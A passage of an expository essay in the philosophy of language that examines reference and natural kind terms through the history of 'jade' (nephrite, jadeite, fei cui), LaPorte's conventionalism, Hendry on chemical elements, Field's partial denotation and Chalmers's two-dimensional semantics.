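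Stanford and Kitcher's account seems to give a more definite answer, but the qua problem returns at the level of structure, because their definition refers to "the" inner constitution as though there could be only one. The carvers list toughness, colour and a smooth polish, and their foils are marble, soapstone and green glass. Nephrite's structure helps to cause the listed properties in every pebble in the heap, and no foil has it, so jade is nephrite. But nephrite and jadeite are both silicates whose crystals lock tightly together, which makes them tough. This broader description also fits every pebble and none of the foils. If it counts as an inner constitution, jadeite was jade from the start.

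On Miller's view, it matters whether the carvers would call jadeite "jade" if they met it. They probably would, so the word already applies to jadeite, unless only the stones in their surroundings count. Ryder's theory favours nephrite, since only nephrite trained the carvers' brains.

If the heap had contained plenty of both minerals from the start, the hybrid theory, taken strictly, implies that carvers who meant to name one mineral failed, because there was no single mineral to name. Devitt's notion of partial reference is less strict. It allows a word to refer partly to each of two things without singling out either, as Raatikainen (2021) explains in *Natural kind terms again*.

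Stanford and Kitcher's namers guessed that the samples shared an inner constitution. If this means a single mineral structure, they guessed wrong, and "jade" may have referred to nothing. That is hard to accept, because the carvers could teach the word, use it to place orders and catch a dealer selling green glass. Raatikainen allows, as Kripke did for a thoroughly mixed sample of gold, that people might instead reconsider the word's role, but that wouldn't settle what the word referred to before. If a looser description of the shared constitution is allowed, "jade" referred to both minerals.

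Miller's account deals best with the mixed heap. The carvers learned to recognise both stones under one name, so the word covers both. However, it may also cover a third look-alike if they cannot tell it from the others. On Ryder's theory, the two minerals would have trained the same cells, so there would be no reason to say that the cells represent one rather than the other. In practice, samples also accumulate over time. Devitt holds that later groundings help to fix reference too, so a word first grounded only in nephrite could come to refer partly to jadeite once carvers had handled enough of it.

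### Does this bring descriptivism back?

Devitt and Sterelny admit that requiring a description for naming takes them part of the way back to descriptivism, but they deny that it takes them all the way. A category such as "animal" is too general to identify a particular kind, and people who pick up the word later don't need even that description.

Raatikainen defends the hybrid theory with Kripke's distinction between fixing a word's reference and giving its meaning. Descriptivism about meaning requires that a description give the word's meaning and that speakers pass it on, so that every competent user associates it with the word. The hybrid theory claims only that a description helps to fix the reference. A word can drift far from the way people first picked something out. For centuries uranium's only use was to colour glass yellow, but few people who use the word today know this, and it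 is not part of what they mean. Raatikainen also points out that if parents named their children with the description "this baby" and the names kept that meaning, all the names would mean the same.

This answers the charge for Devitt and Sterelny, whose description is thin. Stanford and Kitcher's description plays a much larger part in fixing the extension. It amounts to "whatever inner constitution causes these properties in these samples and is missing from those foils", which is enough to fix the extension if the namers' guess is right and only one constitution fits. A descriptivist could fairly claim this as a description, and causal descriptivists do build facts about causes into the descriptions they use. But the descriptivist could not then say that the extension is fixed by what is in the speaker's head. Oscar and his twin might share the list of properties and have foils that look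 just the same. Because their description doesn't specify the inner constitution, the extension still depends on what their samples are made of, and Oscar's are H2O while his twin's are XYZ.

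## What happened to the word "jade" when two minerals were found?

Chinese and European speakers started with different minerals. Chinese speakers prized nephrite above all other stones and called it yù, but the first stone that Europeans called "jade" was jadeite.

### Two words and their first samples

In *Broken Bangle*, Liu, Hughes and colleagues (2025) date the earliest working of nephrite in China to between 8000 and 7000 BC. Roughly 3,000 years ago, people began collecting it around the oasis of Hetian, or Khotan, in what is now Xinjiang. Hetian's near-white stone became the standard for judging all other yù. But in *Understanding Chinese jade in a world context*, Barnes (2018) reports that stone from Manas, in northern Xinjiang, dominated from the eighth century to the nineteenth. She also warns against assuming that everything called jade is true jade.

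The European word came from the Americas. Howard's *Jadeite* traces its first recorded use to a book on New World medicines that Nicolás Monardes published in 1565. Monardes, a physician in Seville who never crossed the Atlantic, wrote of a *piedra de ijada*, or stone of the loin. Howard says that the Spanish saw people in Mexico taking the powdered stone for internal disorders. Liu and colleagues found no direct evidence that the Aztecs used it to treat the kidneys. They suspect that the Spanish guessed this use from the shape of the beads and the way people wore them. In French the stone became *l'ejade*, a feminine noun that appears in a letter of 1633, and later writers turned this into the masculine *le jade*.

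According to the American Museum of Natural History's *"Jade" By Any Other Name*, the American supply of jade had disappeared by the middle of the seventeenth century. Europeans forgot the stone and applied its name to the nephrite in carvings arriving from China. The word had therefore passed from jadeite to nephrite two centuries before a chemist distinguished the two minerals.

### Nephrite, fei cui and jadeite

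The Latin for "stone of the loin" was *lapis nephriticus*, from the Greek word for kidney, and mineralogists shortened it to "nephrite". The museum credits this to the German geologist A. G. Werner in 1780. Hacking (2007), in *The contingencies of ambiguity*, credits the Swede Axel von Cronstedt in 1758, in a passage that *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle* reprints. The dates are easy to reconcile, because Werner's German translation of Cronstedt appeared in 1780, although Liu and colleagues find Werner using the word as early as 1774. Hacking adds that these mineralogists probably, but not certainly, had samples of nephrite. They may have adopted a scientific name before they had a clear idea of the stone.

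Meanwhile, a new green stone was reaching China from Burma. Chinese speakers called it fei cui, also their word for the kingfisher. The historian Sun Laichen found that people in Yunnan, the province on the Burmese border, were using the name for the Burmese stone by 1719. Traders brought the stone into China in large quantities only after hostilities between the two countries ended in 1784.

In the 1840s the French chemist Alexis Damour analysed a milky white piece of jade, cut in India but probably from China, and found that it was closest to tremolite, a mineral of the amphibole group. In 1863 he turned to bright green objects that French soldiers had looted from the Summer Palace near Beijing. People in Paris already called their material green jade, and Damour wanted to know whether it differed from white jade only in colour. He found that its composition was also different and proposed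 the name *jadéite* for the new mineral. Mineralogists later placed it in another group, the pyroxenes.

In 1881 Damour found that Burmese jadeite matched the stone from the Americas, which was the first stone Europeans called jade. The names had thus ended up the wrong way round. "Nephrite" comes from the American stone's supposed use as a kidney cure, but the name now belonged to a stone that had never been used that way. The original jade was called "jadeite", which sounds like a by-product of jade. The American and Burmese stones also matched only approximately. The geologist Henry Washington reported in 1922 that American jade usually contains a good deal of two other minerals, diopside and albite, and he wanted to give it its own name, "mayaite".

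### How different are the two stones?

The table gives typical values. Hardness is on the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by their ability to scratch one another.

| | Nephrite | Jadeite |
|---|---|---|
| Mineral group | Amphibole | Pyroxene |
| Composition | Ca2(Mg,Fe)5Si8O22(OH)2, with little iron in white stones | NaAlSi2O6 |
| Density (g/cm³) | About 2.9 to 3.0 | 3.24 to 3.43 |
| Hardness (Mohs) | 6 to 6.5 | 6.5 to 7 |

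Both stones are exceptionally tough, meaning that they resist breaking, which is different from being hard. According to the museum, a hammer blow rarely breaks either one. Nephrite is tough because its tiny fibres lock together like felt. The toughness of both stones lets carvers cut them into fine, intricate shapes with little risk of breaking them.

Unlike Putnam's two liquids, jadeite and nephrite differ in ways that people can notice without any chemistry. Jadeite is denser, so a jadeite bangle weighs over a tenth more than a nephrite bangle of the same size. The range of colours differs too. Howard Hansford, a historian of Chinese art, wrote in 1948 that fei cui comes in a brilliant russet red that is missing from the nephrite of Khotan.

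### Was Putnam right about the Chinese?

In a passage only a few sentences long, Putnam writes that the term "jade" applies to two minerals, although "the Chinese do not recognize a difference". He names the metals in each mineral and marvels that such different microstructures produce "the same unique textural qualities". He gets the metals right but omits the silicon and oxygen that make up most of the atoms in both minerals. His remark about texture is fair if he means toughness.

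The Chinese could and did tell the stones apart, so the claim about them is wrong if it means otherwise. The Qing scholar Ji Yun, writing in the 1790s, recalled that people once did not consider the fei cui of Yunnan to be jade. By the time he wrote, it cost far more than what he called real jade. Buyers would not have paid so much more for fei cui if they had seen no difference between the two stones.

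Liu and colleagues quote Ji in a machine translation, as they do most of their Chinese sources. But people who wrote in English also support the conclusion that Chinese buyers distinguished the stones. The American geologist Raphael Pumpelly, who travelled in China in the 1860s, listed "jade of various colors" separately from feitsui, his spelling of fei cui, and thought the Chinese perhaps prized it above every other stone. Hansford also treated the two as different materials with different names. The more specific claim that people at first refused to count fei cui as jade depends on the translation of Ji.

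Some evidence supports Putnam. Stephen Bushnell, a British writer on Chinese art, reported in 1904 that "fei ts'ui" had originally meant only the emerald-green variety and that people had since extended it to all jadeite. If so, the name at first depended on colour, and a buyer of white jadeite in 1800 might not have distinguished it from nephrite.

Putnam might also have meant only that Chinese speakers call both stones yù, which is true. But they also use the word for agate, jasper, carnelian, lapis lazuli, turquoise and many other stones that carve and polish well, and Liu and colleagues conclude that Chinese has no exact equivalent of "jade". Yù also seems to have a narrower sense, since Ji could contrast fei cui with "real jade" and expect readers to understand him. If Putnam took yù to be the Chinese for "jade", his comparison was faulty.

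Putnam's main point survives, because the English word "jade" does apply to two minerals. But his remark suggests that people used one word because they had not noticed two stones. People in China had noticed and went on using yù for both, so ignorance of microstructure cannot explain their use of one word.

### Did users extend the word by decision?

In *Chemical Kind Term Reference and the Discovery of Essence*, LaPorte (2003) argues that speakers decided to extend the word "jade" to the second mineral. In his view, their earlier usage did not require this, so they could have refused without making a mistake. He rejects the idea that scientists discover what an old word had named all along.

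People in China had prized nephrite as yù for thousands of years when fei cui, a stone with a different microstructure, arrived. This is about as close as history comes to a shipment of XYZ from Twin Earth. If the structure of the old samples had fixed the word's extension, the new stone would have been false yù, but it came to count as yù. Hacking credits LaPorte with looking at jade more closely than Putnam did, and this episode counts against the view that hidden structure always determines what a word applies to.

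Ji's account is weaker evidence that speakers decided to extend the word to fei cui. He describes a change in esteem and price but still reserves "real jade" for the older stone, so at least one well-informed user had not extended the word in its strict sense. In the broad sense, speakers may have had nothing to decide, because if yù already covered agate and turquoise, it could have covered fei cui as soon as the stone arrived.

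The European history also raises another problem for LaPorte. Hacking points out that the stone from the Americas was jadeite. Europeans therefore started with a word for jadeite, applied it to nephrite without realising that the mineral was different, and were using it for both by the time Damour analysed the looted carvings in 1863. They did not extend a word for nephrite to jadeite that year, because the word already covered jadeite.

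LaPorte's best reply is that Europeans made the decision after they learned that there were two minerals. They could then have kept "jade" for just one of them. They would have chosen jadeite if they had gone by the first samples, or nephrite if they had gone by most of the carvings in their collections. Instead, they kept the word for both. A causal theorist can answer that this was no decision either, because Europeans were only continuing to use the word as before. By 1863 they had applied "jade" to plenty of both minerals, which on Devitt's account could make it refer partly to each.

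In 2020 the philosopher of chemistry Eric Scerri criticised LaPorte's treatment of jade and ruby, partly because he thought LaPorte confused composition with structure. Diamond and graphite have the same composition, pure carbon, but their atoms are arranged in different structures. The confusion matters little for jade, since its two minerals differ in both composition and structure. It could matter more for gems such as ruby and sapphire, which are both the mineral corundum but which jewellers distinguish by colour.

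Scerri also argues that anyone looking for natural kinds has to stop at some level of detail, because physics can go on dividing things until no kinds are left. Damour stopped at the mineral when he studied jade, and his answer of two kinds depends on that choice.

### Is jade still a kind?

Longy (2018), in *Do we need two notions of natural kind to account for the history of "jade"?*, argues that "jade" behaved like any other natural kind term until the 1860s and still does, rather than becoming a mere label for two unrelated things. In her view, philosophers have been using one notion of a natural kind for incompatible purposes. She proposes separate notions of scientific kinds, such as jadeite and nephrite, and common kinds, such as jade.

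Longy's argument relies partly on imagined cases of new materials that look and feel like jade. On the surface view, these would count as jade at once, but Longy thinks speakers would hesitate. Gemmologists already withhold the word in a similar case. At Xiuyan in north-eastern China, nephrite occurs in close contact with another green stone, serpentine, and a single carving may contain both. By convention, gemmologists call the nephrite part jade but not the serpentine part. This supports Longy's view of the English word as experts use it, but not of yù, which covers a much wider range of stones.

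Longy also argues that common kinds are more than classes because they support inferences and explanations. Someone who learns that a bowl is jade can expect it to survive knocks that would break most stones, and can explain how the carver got its walls so thin. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim had used jade as an example of a category too mixed to support scientific laws. Both can be right, because carvers need less from a category than scientists do. The harder problem for Longy is to say where common kinds end. "Culinary vegetable" also supports some useful predictions, and few people would call that a natural kind of any sort. She could reply that jade is tough because of the way its crystals lock together, whereas vegetables are grouped by how cooks use them. But she would then be appealing to hidden structure again, though at a coarser level than the structure that distinguishes the two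 minerals.

### The second mineral turns out to be several

Gemmologists have since found that much of what they called jadeite is not a single mineral. In 1930 the French mineralogist Alfred Lacroix pointed out that the gem is a rock made mainly of the mineral jadeite, and he called the rock jadeitite. Later analyses found two more pyroxenes in Burmese stones, kosmochlor in 1984 and omphacite in 1998. Some fine green pieces are mostly omphacite. Nephrite is a rock too, and the International Mineralogical Association stopped counting it as a mineral in 1978.

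Liu and colleagues want gemmologists to replace "jadeite" with "fei cui" as the name of the rock. They argue that a rock should not share a name with a mineral, because nobody could then tell which one a speaker meant. They also doubt that a laboratory can reliably identify the main mineral without destroying the stone. One vivid green gem looked uniform under the microscope, but tests gave the signature of jadeite on the top, omphacite on the underside, and something in between on the side.

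Research other than *Broken Bangle* also supports the finding that these stones are mixtures. Leander Franz and colleagues studied jadeite, omphacite and kosmochlor in Burmese jade in 2014, but they drew the opposite practical conclusion. They proposed testing each stone at twenty or more points and naming it after its most abundant mineral. Liu and colleagues reply that a necklace of 100 beads would then need at least 2,000 tests, and that no one asks for this with lapis lazuli, which is also a mixture.

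According to Liu and colleagues, Hong Kong adopted "fei cui" for the whole group in 2016 and dropped the separate mineral names. They report that neither Hong Kong nor mainland China requires detailed analysis of a stone's composition, and that the mainland's national standard requires "arts & crafts value" as well as the right sort of rock. By that description, a lump of pyroxene rock too low in quality to carve is not fei cui, so the official kind depends on both structure and use.

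Liu and Hughes, who give this account of the standards, have a stake in them. Liu worked on the Hong Kong testing project, and Hughes advises the association behind it. That association and a fei cui dealer sponsored their book. Some critics suspect that the rules are loose so that traders can sell low-grade stone under a prized name. Liu and Hughes deny this, though they say openly that gemmology exists to serve trade and that the Chinese name would make better advertising. The change of name is not yet widespread. The World Jewellery Confederation (CIBJO) considered a proposal for it in 2019, and Hughes's own laboratory has used "fei cui" on its reports since 2023.

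The paper's historical case is also weaker than it suggests. It presents "fei cui" as the gem's original name and more than a thousand years old. The word is that old, but the paper concedes that the stone it named in the eleventh century was probably not the Burmese one. The paper's evidence for the modern use begins in 1719. That is still well before Damour, but it means that "fei cui" had changed its reference too, from one green stone to another.

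The mixture also occurs in old objects. Liu's analysis found that a court bead, thought to date from the Qing dynasty, was mostly omphacite with some jadeite. A courtier who called it fei cui would have been using the word as people around him did. A Paris dealer who called it jadeite in 1900 would have been wrong if he meant Damour's mineral, but right if "jadeite" already meant whatever green rock came from the Burmese mines. He probably never distinguished the two meanings, because he had no reason to yet.

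## Was the right answer already settled before the discovery?

By 1863 Europeans were calling two minerals "jade" without knowing it. Realists such as Putnam hold that words like this usually have a definite extension before anyone understands the stuff, and that scientists later discover what that extension is. LaPorte holds that a word's earlier use often leaves its extension open, and that speakers later choose how to settle it. If the extension of "jade" was already fixed in 1800, a man who used the word for the wrong stone that year was mistaken, even if nobody could have corrected him. He made no mistake if the extension was still open.

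### Archimedes' gold

Putnam claims that the Greek word for gold had the same, or very nearly the same, extension for Archimedes as "gold" has now. When Archimedes called a piece of metal gold, he was claiming that it had the same general hidden structure as ordinary local gold. So Putnam thinks Archimedes would have been wrong about the look-alike metal, and would have admitted it after seeing the experiments.

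The rival view, operationalism, holds that "gold" means whatever passes the tests in use at the time. The odd metal would then have been gold in ancient Syracuse, and "gold" would have changed its meaning when the tests improved. Putnam sees two motives for this view. One is doubt about who is entitled to say that Archimedes was wrong. Putnam answers that we are, using the best theory available. Someone who thinks our theory describes the same metal no better than Archimedes's did should stop talking about extensions, because a word's extension is what the word is true of. The other motive is dislike of claims that nobody at the time could check. Putnam replies that Archimedes could have checked something important, since he could have seen that the metal behaved oddly without knowing why.

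Putnam also appeals to scientific practice. Scientists talk as if later theories describe the same things as earlier ones, only better, and he thinks they could not otherwise communicate their results. This is a good reason to think that Archimedes and a modern chemist are both talking about gold, but a weaker reason to think that Archimedes' word had an exact boundary. The two could share a subject even if it was undecided whether his word applied to some strange alloy. Putnam admits that nobody can be certain ancient Greek kind words worked as English ones do.

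### What Lavoisier intended

Hendry (2006), in *Elements, Compounds, and Other Chemical Kinds*, bases a defence on documents rather than an imagined conversation. Antoine Lavoisier introduced the names "hydrogen" and "oxygen" in the 1780s. Officially, he treated a substance as simple until someone broke it down. But his theory of acids required more of an element. Oxygen had to be a component of many substances, survive chemical change, and help explain how its compounds behave.

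Hendry argues that nuclear charge, the number of protons in an atom's nucleus, is the property that meets these requirements. It survives chemical change and determines nearly all chemical behaviour, whereas differences in atomic weight between forms of the same element usually affect that behaviour very little. Lavoisier's methods of preparing hydrogen also collected atoms with one proton, whatever their weight. On this account, his word "hydrogen" already applied to deuterium before chemists identified this heavy form of hydrogen in 1931.

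Chemists did not find this obvious. Friedrich Paneth argued in 1916 for defining elements by nuclear charge, and the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry adopted this definition in 1923, but chemists continued to debate it. The new definition meant giving up John Dalton's idea that all the atoms of an element are identical. In the 1930s Ida Noddack argued that the two forms of hydrogen were chemically different because electrolysis can separate them, and she proposed a system of some 260 elements. Hendry can reply that people often argue about questions that already have answers. But his own answer depends on which of the chemists' assumptions count as part of what they meant by an element. If Dalton's assumption had counted, "hydrogen" might have been true of only one form, or of neither.

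A more modest defence is that chemists made a choice, but not an arbitrary one. Declos, in *Sur la « découverte » de l'essence*, calls such choices "empirically motivated", a phrase he takes from Alexander Bird, who wrote the Routledge chapter *Discovering the Essences of Natural Kinds*. Hendry agrees that the 1923 decision was by far the most natural one, given what chemists knew about isotopes, forms of an element that differ only in atomic weight. But he recognises that this is not enough for a realist, who has to show that earlier usage had already settled the matter.

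Hendry also concedes that words such as "gold" and "iron", which people had used since ancient times, may have had partly indeterminate extensions where their users lacked Lavoisier's intentions. He doesn't know when those intentions first appeared. He extends his argument from hydrogen to water only on the condition that the same interests govern the names of compounds. A chemist in 1800 might well have had those interests, but a sailor asking for water in 1700 probably did not.

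### Open texture

A word has what the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called "open texture" if its meaning does not settle whether it applies to cases its users have not met. This differs from ordinary vagueness. Everyone knows that "tall" has borderline cases, but a word with open texture can seem exact until an unexpected case turns up.

LaPorte's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004) argues that for many kind words, the right answer was not settled before the discovery. Scientists discover the facts that a classification relies on, but they also change how people use the words. In his view, this is how "Whales are mammals, not fish" came to be true. He still accepts the causal theory of reference, and he thinks a rough description can deal with the qua problem. When Henry Fairfield Osborn published the name *Tyrannosaurus rex* in 1905, he specified that it named the species of a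 certain fossil, so it could not have named dinosaurs in general. LaPorte thinks a theory of reference should allow for exactly the indeterminacy that is "really in the language".

Neil Levy, reviewing *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, explains the thesis with monotremes, the egg-laying animals that include the platypus. On LaPorte's view, the earlier use of "mammal" did not determine whether monotremes were mammals. Biologists could have excluded them because they lay eggs, or decided that "mammal" named no natural kind, as they did with "algae". But they could not reasonably have decided that whales were rodents.

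"Topaz" at first applied only to a yellow stone, but people extended it to blue stones with basically the same microstructure. They kept "ruby" for red stones, although sapphires have basically the same structure. People can therefore go by structure with one word and by colour with another, but this alone does not show that either word's meaning was unsettled beforehand. Perhaps buyers had always wanted rubies for their redness but cared more about what sort of stone a topaz was. LaPorte needs evidence that people used the two words in the same way before anyone found blue topaz.

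John Dupré, reviewing LaPorte's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, supports him on this point. Experts persuaded the public that whales are not fish, but they did not try to change how people used "jade". Dupré sees no consistent policy behind such outcomes, and this inconsistency is hard to explain if people were always trying to apply words according to microstructure. But he doubts LaPorte's further claim that words tend to become more precise, and he sees no benefit in persuading people that birds are dinosaurs.

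### Deuterium Earth

LaPorte's main thought experiment changes Putnam's story so that the strange liquid is a form of H2O. As Declos retells it, a team of scientists sets out in 1900, before anyone knows about isotopes, and has no contact with Earth for thirty years. On a planet they call Deuterium Earth, the lakes hold a liquid that looks like water but kills organisms from Earth and freezes and boils at different temperatures. The team finds that the liquid's hydrogen atoms each have an extra neutron and concludes that it is not water.

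When the travellers return, the scientists who stayed at home disagree with them. The scientists at home have learned about isotopes in the meantime and decided that an element's atomic number defines it. They call the liquid "heavy water", count it as a variety of water, and point out that ordinary water contains traces of it.

LaPorte thinks neither group has made a mistake. If the travellers were entitled to their conclusion, the other group did not discover that heavy water is water. Nobody discovered that water is H2O either, because heavy water is H2O but is not water on the travellers' usage. "Water is H2O" became true when people chose the wider use of the word "water".

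This can sound as if people decide what water essentially is. According to Declos, LaPorte replied in 2010 that we choose which essence to attach our word to, but we don't create the essence. If we had adopted the narrower use, "water is H2O" would have been false, but it would have been about a different kind of liquid. LaPorte therefore thinks the world contains many overlapping kinds, more than scientists have names for. Declos sees an advantage in this view, because if only one real kind corresponded to the old word, and chemists could reasonably have chosen another, they would have been lucky to pick the right one. A realist like Hendry would deny that they could reasonably have chosen differently.

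Ordinary water contains traces of heavy water, but this does not settle the dispute, because river water also contains silt, and silt is not water. Hendry has a better argument for the scientists at home. The isotopes of hydrogen differ in behaviour far more than those of other elements, and he calls them "a monster, not a paradigm". The heavy form slows some processes in living things six- or sevenfold, while the two main isotopes of chlorine differ in reaction speed by only about one per cent. Chemists want one rule for all the elements, so it makes sense for them to ignore the exception. But someone who only wants to know what is safe to drink does not need a rule that also covers chlorine. LaPorte's story is therefore more convincing for the everyday word "water" than for the chemists' term.

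### Where the islanders first see an aeroplane

The philosopher Mark Wilson showed in *Predicate Meets Property* (1982) that whether people apply a word to a new kind of thing can depend on accident. He imagines islanders who have a word for birds but have never seen an aircraft. In one version, they first see an aeroplane in flight, call it a bird, and go on calling aeroplanes birds. In the other, they first see one on the ground and never think of calling it a bird. In both versions, they believe they are using the word as they always have.

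The two versions are identical until the aeroplane arrives, so it is hard to see how the word could already have applied to aeroplanes in one and not in the other. Putnam could say that the first islanders are mistaken because an aeroplane's inner structure is nothing like a bird's. But that assumes they had always meant the word to go by inner structure, and nothing in the story suggests they did. Before the aeroplane arrived, there may have been no fact about whether the word applied to aeroplanes.

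Alessandra Tanesini (2014) defends another response, temporal externalism, which holds that what a word means now depends partly on what happens later. Each group of islanders would then be right about its own past use, but the groups would have meant different things the day before the aeroplane arrived, even though nothing about them or their island differed at the time. People who already find it odd that meaning depends on unseen chemistry are likely to find this view even odder.

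Wilson's story also weakens the evidence from Archimedes. If Archimedes had first seen the odd metal made into a fine crown that never tarnished, he might have said there were two sorts of gold, and felt just as sure that he was using the word as before.

### Newton's "mass"

If a word has no single extension, we still need a way to say which of the old sentences were true. Hartry Field proposed one for words that, like "jade" on Devitt's account, refer partly to each of several things. He calls this partial denotation. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his 1973 example, the word "mass" as followers of Isaac Newton used it. After Einstein, it could stand for either of two quantities. Proper mass is the same however fast a body moves. Relativistic mass increases with speed:

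relativistic mass = proper mass / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, the square root is 0.8, so the relativistic mass is 1.25 times the proper mass. At everyday speeds the two are almost equal, and Newton had no reason to distinguish them.

On Field's rule, a sentence is true if it is true on every candidate referent, false if it is false on every candidate, and otherwise neither. "Jupiter has more mass than the Moon" is true because it holds for both relativistic mass and proper mass. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is neither true nor false. It holds for relativistic mass, as the physicist Matt Strassler notes, but with proper mass the formula gives a momentum that is a fifth too small at 60 per cent of the speed of light. "A body's mass does not depend on its speed" is also neither, because it is true only of proper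 mass.

Newton accepted both of the last two sentences. If we join them with "and", the result is false on each candidate, because each candidate makes one half false. Field's rule therefore lets us say that Newton's mechanics was false as a whole without deciding which of the two quantities he meant.

### Three sentences about jade

The same rule applies to "jade" as Europeans used it before 1863. Suppose the candidates are nephrite alone, jadeite alone, and either mineral.

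| Sentence | Nephrite alone | Jadeite alone | Either mineral | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jade scratches marble." | True | True | True | True |
| "Jade breaks as easily as glass." | False | False | False | False |
| "Every piece of jade is more than three times as dense as water." | False | True | False | Neither |

Jadeite and nephrite are both harder than marble, and neither breaks easily. All jadeite is more than three times as dense as water, but many pieces of nephrite are slightly less dense than that.

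The rule gives a strange result for a simpler sentence. Suppose a dealer in 1850 pointed at a nephrite bowl and said, "This is jade." He surely said something true, but the rule makes his sentence neither true nor false, because it is false if "jade" means jadeite alone and true on the other two candidates.

One way to avoid this is to admit only candidates that cover everything Europeans already confidently called "jade". Since they had applied the word to both minerals, neither mineral alone would qualify. The dealer's sentence would then be true, and the sentence about density would be false rather than neither true nor false. The remaining candidates would be "either mineral" and wider groupings, such as any tough stone whose crystals lock tightly together. These differ only over stones that Europeans had not yet encountered, where LaPorte expects to find open texture. Field's rule determines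 what follows from a list of candidates, but we need some other way to draw up the list.

Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argues that imprecise definitions do not normally make the reference of scientific terms indeterminate. That fits the dealer's shop, where all the remaining candidates classify every piece of jade the same way. The imprecision matters only when a stone arrives that they classify differently.

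### What could historical records show?

The later history of "mass" shows how historical records can reveal a decision about how to use a word. Brown (2007), in *On the concept of mass in relativity*, reports that physicists increasingly use the word for proper mass alone. They argued about which definition was more logical and less confusing for beginners. People who argue in this way are choosing a definition. If they thought they were making a discovery, we would expect them to withdraw earlier claims and say that their predecessors had been wrong.

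Evidence could also come from two communities that used a word in the same way, learned the same facts, and then applied it to different things. If neither thought the other mistaken, their earlier use probably hadn't settled what the word applied to. To support the opposite view, a realist can look for people who rejected things that passed the usual tests before they could explain what was wrong with them. Goldsmiths who did this, for example, were already judging gold by more than its appearance.

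The evidence about heavy water is limited. An August 1934 newspaper article in the Papers Past archive, quoting the Yorkshire Post, described heavy water as consisting simply of hydrogen and oxygen, "like ordinary water". By March 1935 Time's *Science* column had the headline "Heavy Waters". The name caught on quickly, which suggests that people did not feel they faced a difficult choice. But a name is weak evidence of what people count as members of a kind. Levy makes this point against LaPorte's use of jade, noting that we sometimes call koalas "bears".

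Even a clear retraction can mislead. Wilson's islanders would feel that they were using the word as before whichever choice they made, and someone who has just adopted a narrower use of "gold" will naturally say that the odd metal never was gold. Old texts raise a similar difficulty. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn remarks that historians regularly find passages in outdated scientific works that make no sense, and that the standard response has been to ignore them or treat them as errors. If an old author applies "water" to something we would exclude, he may have made a mistake, or his word may have had a wider extension than ours.

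Records can rule out a candidate extension that conflicts with how people used a word. The remaining candidates all fit the recorded uses and differ only over things those speakers never encountered. For example, a ship's log might show that a sailor in 1700 refused brackish water, but it could not show what he would have called a barrel of heavy water.

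## Can a description account for Twin Earth after all?

Oscar might describe water in terms of his own surroundings, as whatever liquid fills the lakes around here, falls as rain and causes the taste and feel he knows. His twin has the same description in mind, but Oscar's lakes hold H2O and his twin's hold XYZ, so the description picks out a different liquid on each planet. A descriptivist can therefore accept Putnam's claim that the two words have different extensions and still hold that each word applies to whatever fits its user's description.

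This reply gives up the idea that a speaker's narrow state fixes the extension by itself. But Raatikainen points out that this idea and descriptivism are separate doctrines, so a descriptivist can drop it.

### Descriptions that mention causes

Descriptivists add the word "actually" to the description to avoid a contradiction. The lakes might have held some other liquid, and water would then have been scarce. If "water" simply meant "the liquid that fills the lakes", this would be contradictory, because whatever filled the lakes would be water. "The liquid that actually fills our lakes" picks out the liquid that fills them in the real world, even when we are discussing how things might have been. This makes the description rigid in Kripke's sense. David Chalmers, in *Two-Dimensional Semantics*, credits Martin Davies and Lloyd Humberstone with an early version of this idea. In 1981 they tentatively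 suggested that "water" might be short for something like "the actual waterish stuff around here".

David Lewis thought that Kripke had refuted only descriptions of famous deeds and other distinctive features. *Fruits of the Causal Theory of Reference* (Soames 2023) quotes Lewis's alternative, that a speaker's description of a place might be "the place I have heard of under" a certain name, or the causal source of the speaker's present use of the name. Lewis refers readers to the causal theorists for the details of the causal link. On this view, called causal descriptivism, the speaker's own description mentions the causal chain. Frederick Kroon, whose 1987 article is titled "Causal Descriptivism", also held that speakers identify the referent by its causal connection to their use of the word.

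In 1994 Lewis gave a longer list of conditions for "water", including being liquid, colourless and odourless, supporting life, being a natural kind, being abundant hereabouts, and being something many people call "water". XYZ meets most of these conditions but is not abundant on Earth. On a cluster theory a thing need only meet enough of the conditions, so the list excludes XYZ only if "abundant hereabouts" counts for more than the others. Sören Häggqvist and Åsa Wikforss, who favour a similar cluster, allow unequal weights.

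In 1998 Frank Jackson argued that a suitable description must exist even if nobody can write it down. Kripke refuted one description after another by imagining a situation and asking what the name would refer to in it. Jackson infers that because readers could answer, they must be relying on something they grasp. Collecting the features they rely on in every possible situation would give a long disjunction that fits the name perfectly. Speakers have this disjunction in mind in the sense that they can give the answer for each case, even if they can't state the pattern. Jackson thus treats Kripke's counterexamples as evidence that speakers do associate a description with the name.

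### Chalmers's two intensions

Chalmers's version does not require anyone to write the description out. He starts from two ways of thinking about lakes of XYZ. If we suppose that chemists have made a mistake and our lakes have held XYZ all along, we should conclude that water is XYZ. If we accept that our lakes hold H2O and ask what would have been true if they had held XYZ instead, the answer is that there would have been no water in them. Philosophers call the first way considering a situation as actual and the second considering it as counterfactual.

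The primary intension of "water" is a function that gives the word's extension in each scenario considered as actual. The secondary intension gives its extension in each possible world considered as counterfactual, once we have fixed which world is actual. A scenario is a possible world with a particular person and time marked in it. The marker matters because Putnam's two planets are in the same universe. Chalmers and Jackson (2001) point out in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* that, given only a complete physical description of such a universe, Oscar could not work out which of the planets he lives on.

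The table shows which of the liquids in the lakes would count as water. Each row gives a hypothesis about which liquid the actual lakes hold, and each column gives a way the lakes might have been. Chalmers works through the H2O and XYZ cases. The entries for mixed lakes extend his table using Putnam's view that if the lakes had been mixed, there would have been two kinds of water.

| Actual lakes | Possible lakes of H2O | Possible lakes of XYZ | Possible lakes of both |
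|---|---|---|---|
| H2O | H2O | Neither | H2O only |
| XYZ | Neither | XYZ | XYZ only |
| Both | H2O | XYZ | Both |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right gives the primary intension. In each of these cells the actual lakes and the lakes we are describing are the same, and "water" is true of everything in them. Our lakes hold H2O, so the secondary intension is the top row, where the word is true only of H2O.

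This explains how "water is H2O" can be necessary although chemists had to discover it. On the top row, only H2O is ever water. On the diagonal, the sentence is false if the actual lakes hold XYZ, so nobody could know it a priori (without evidence from experience). "The liquid in the lakes is water" and the statement that Kripke's stick was a metre long have the opposite pattern. The first is true all along the diagonal but false in the middle of the top row.

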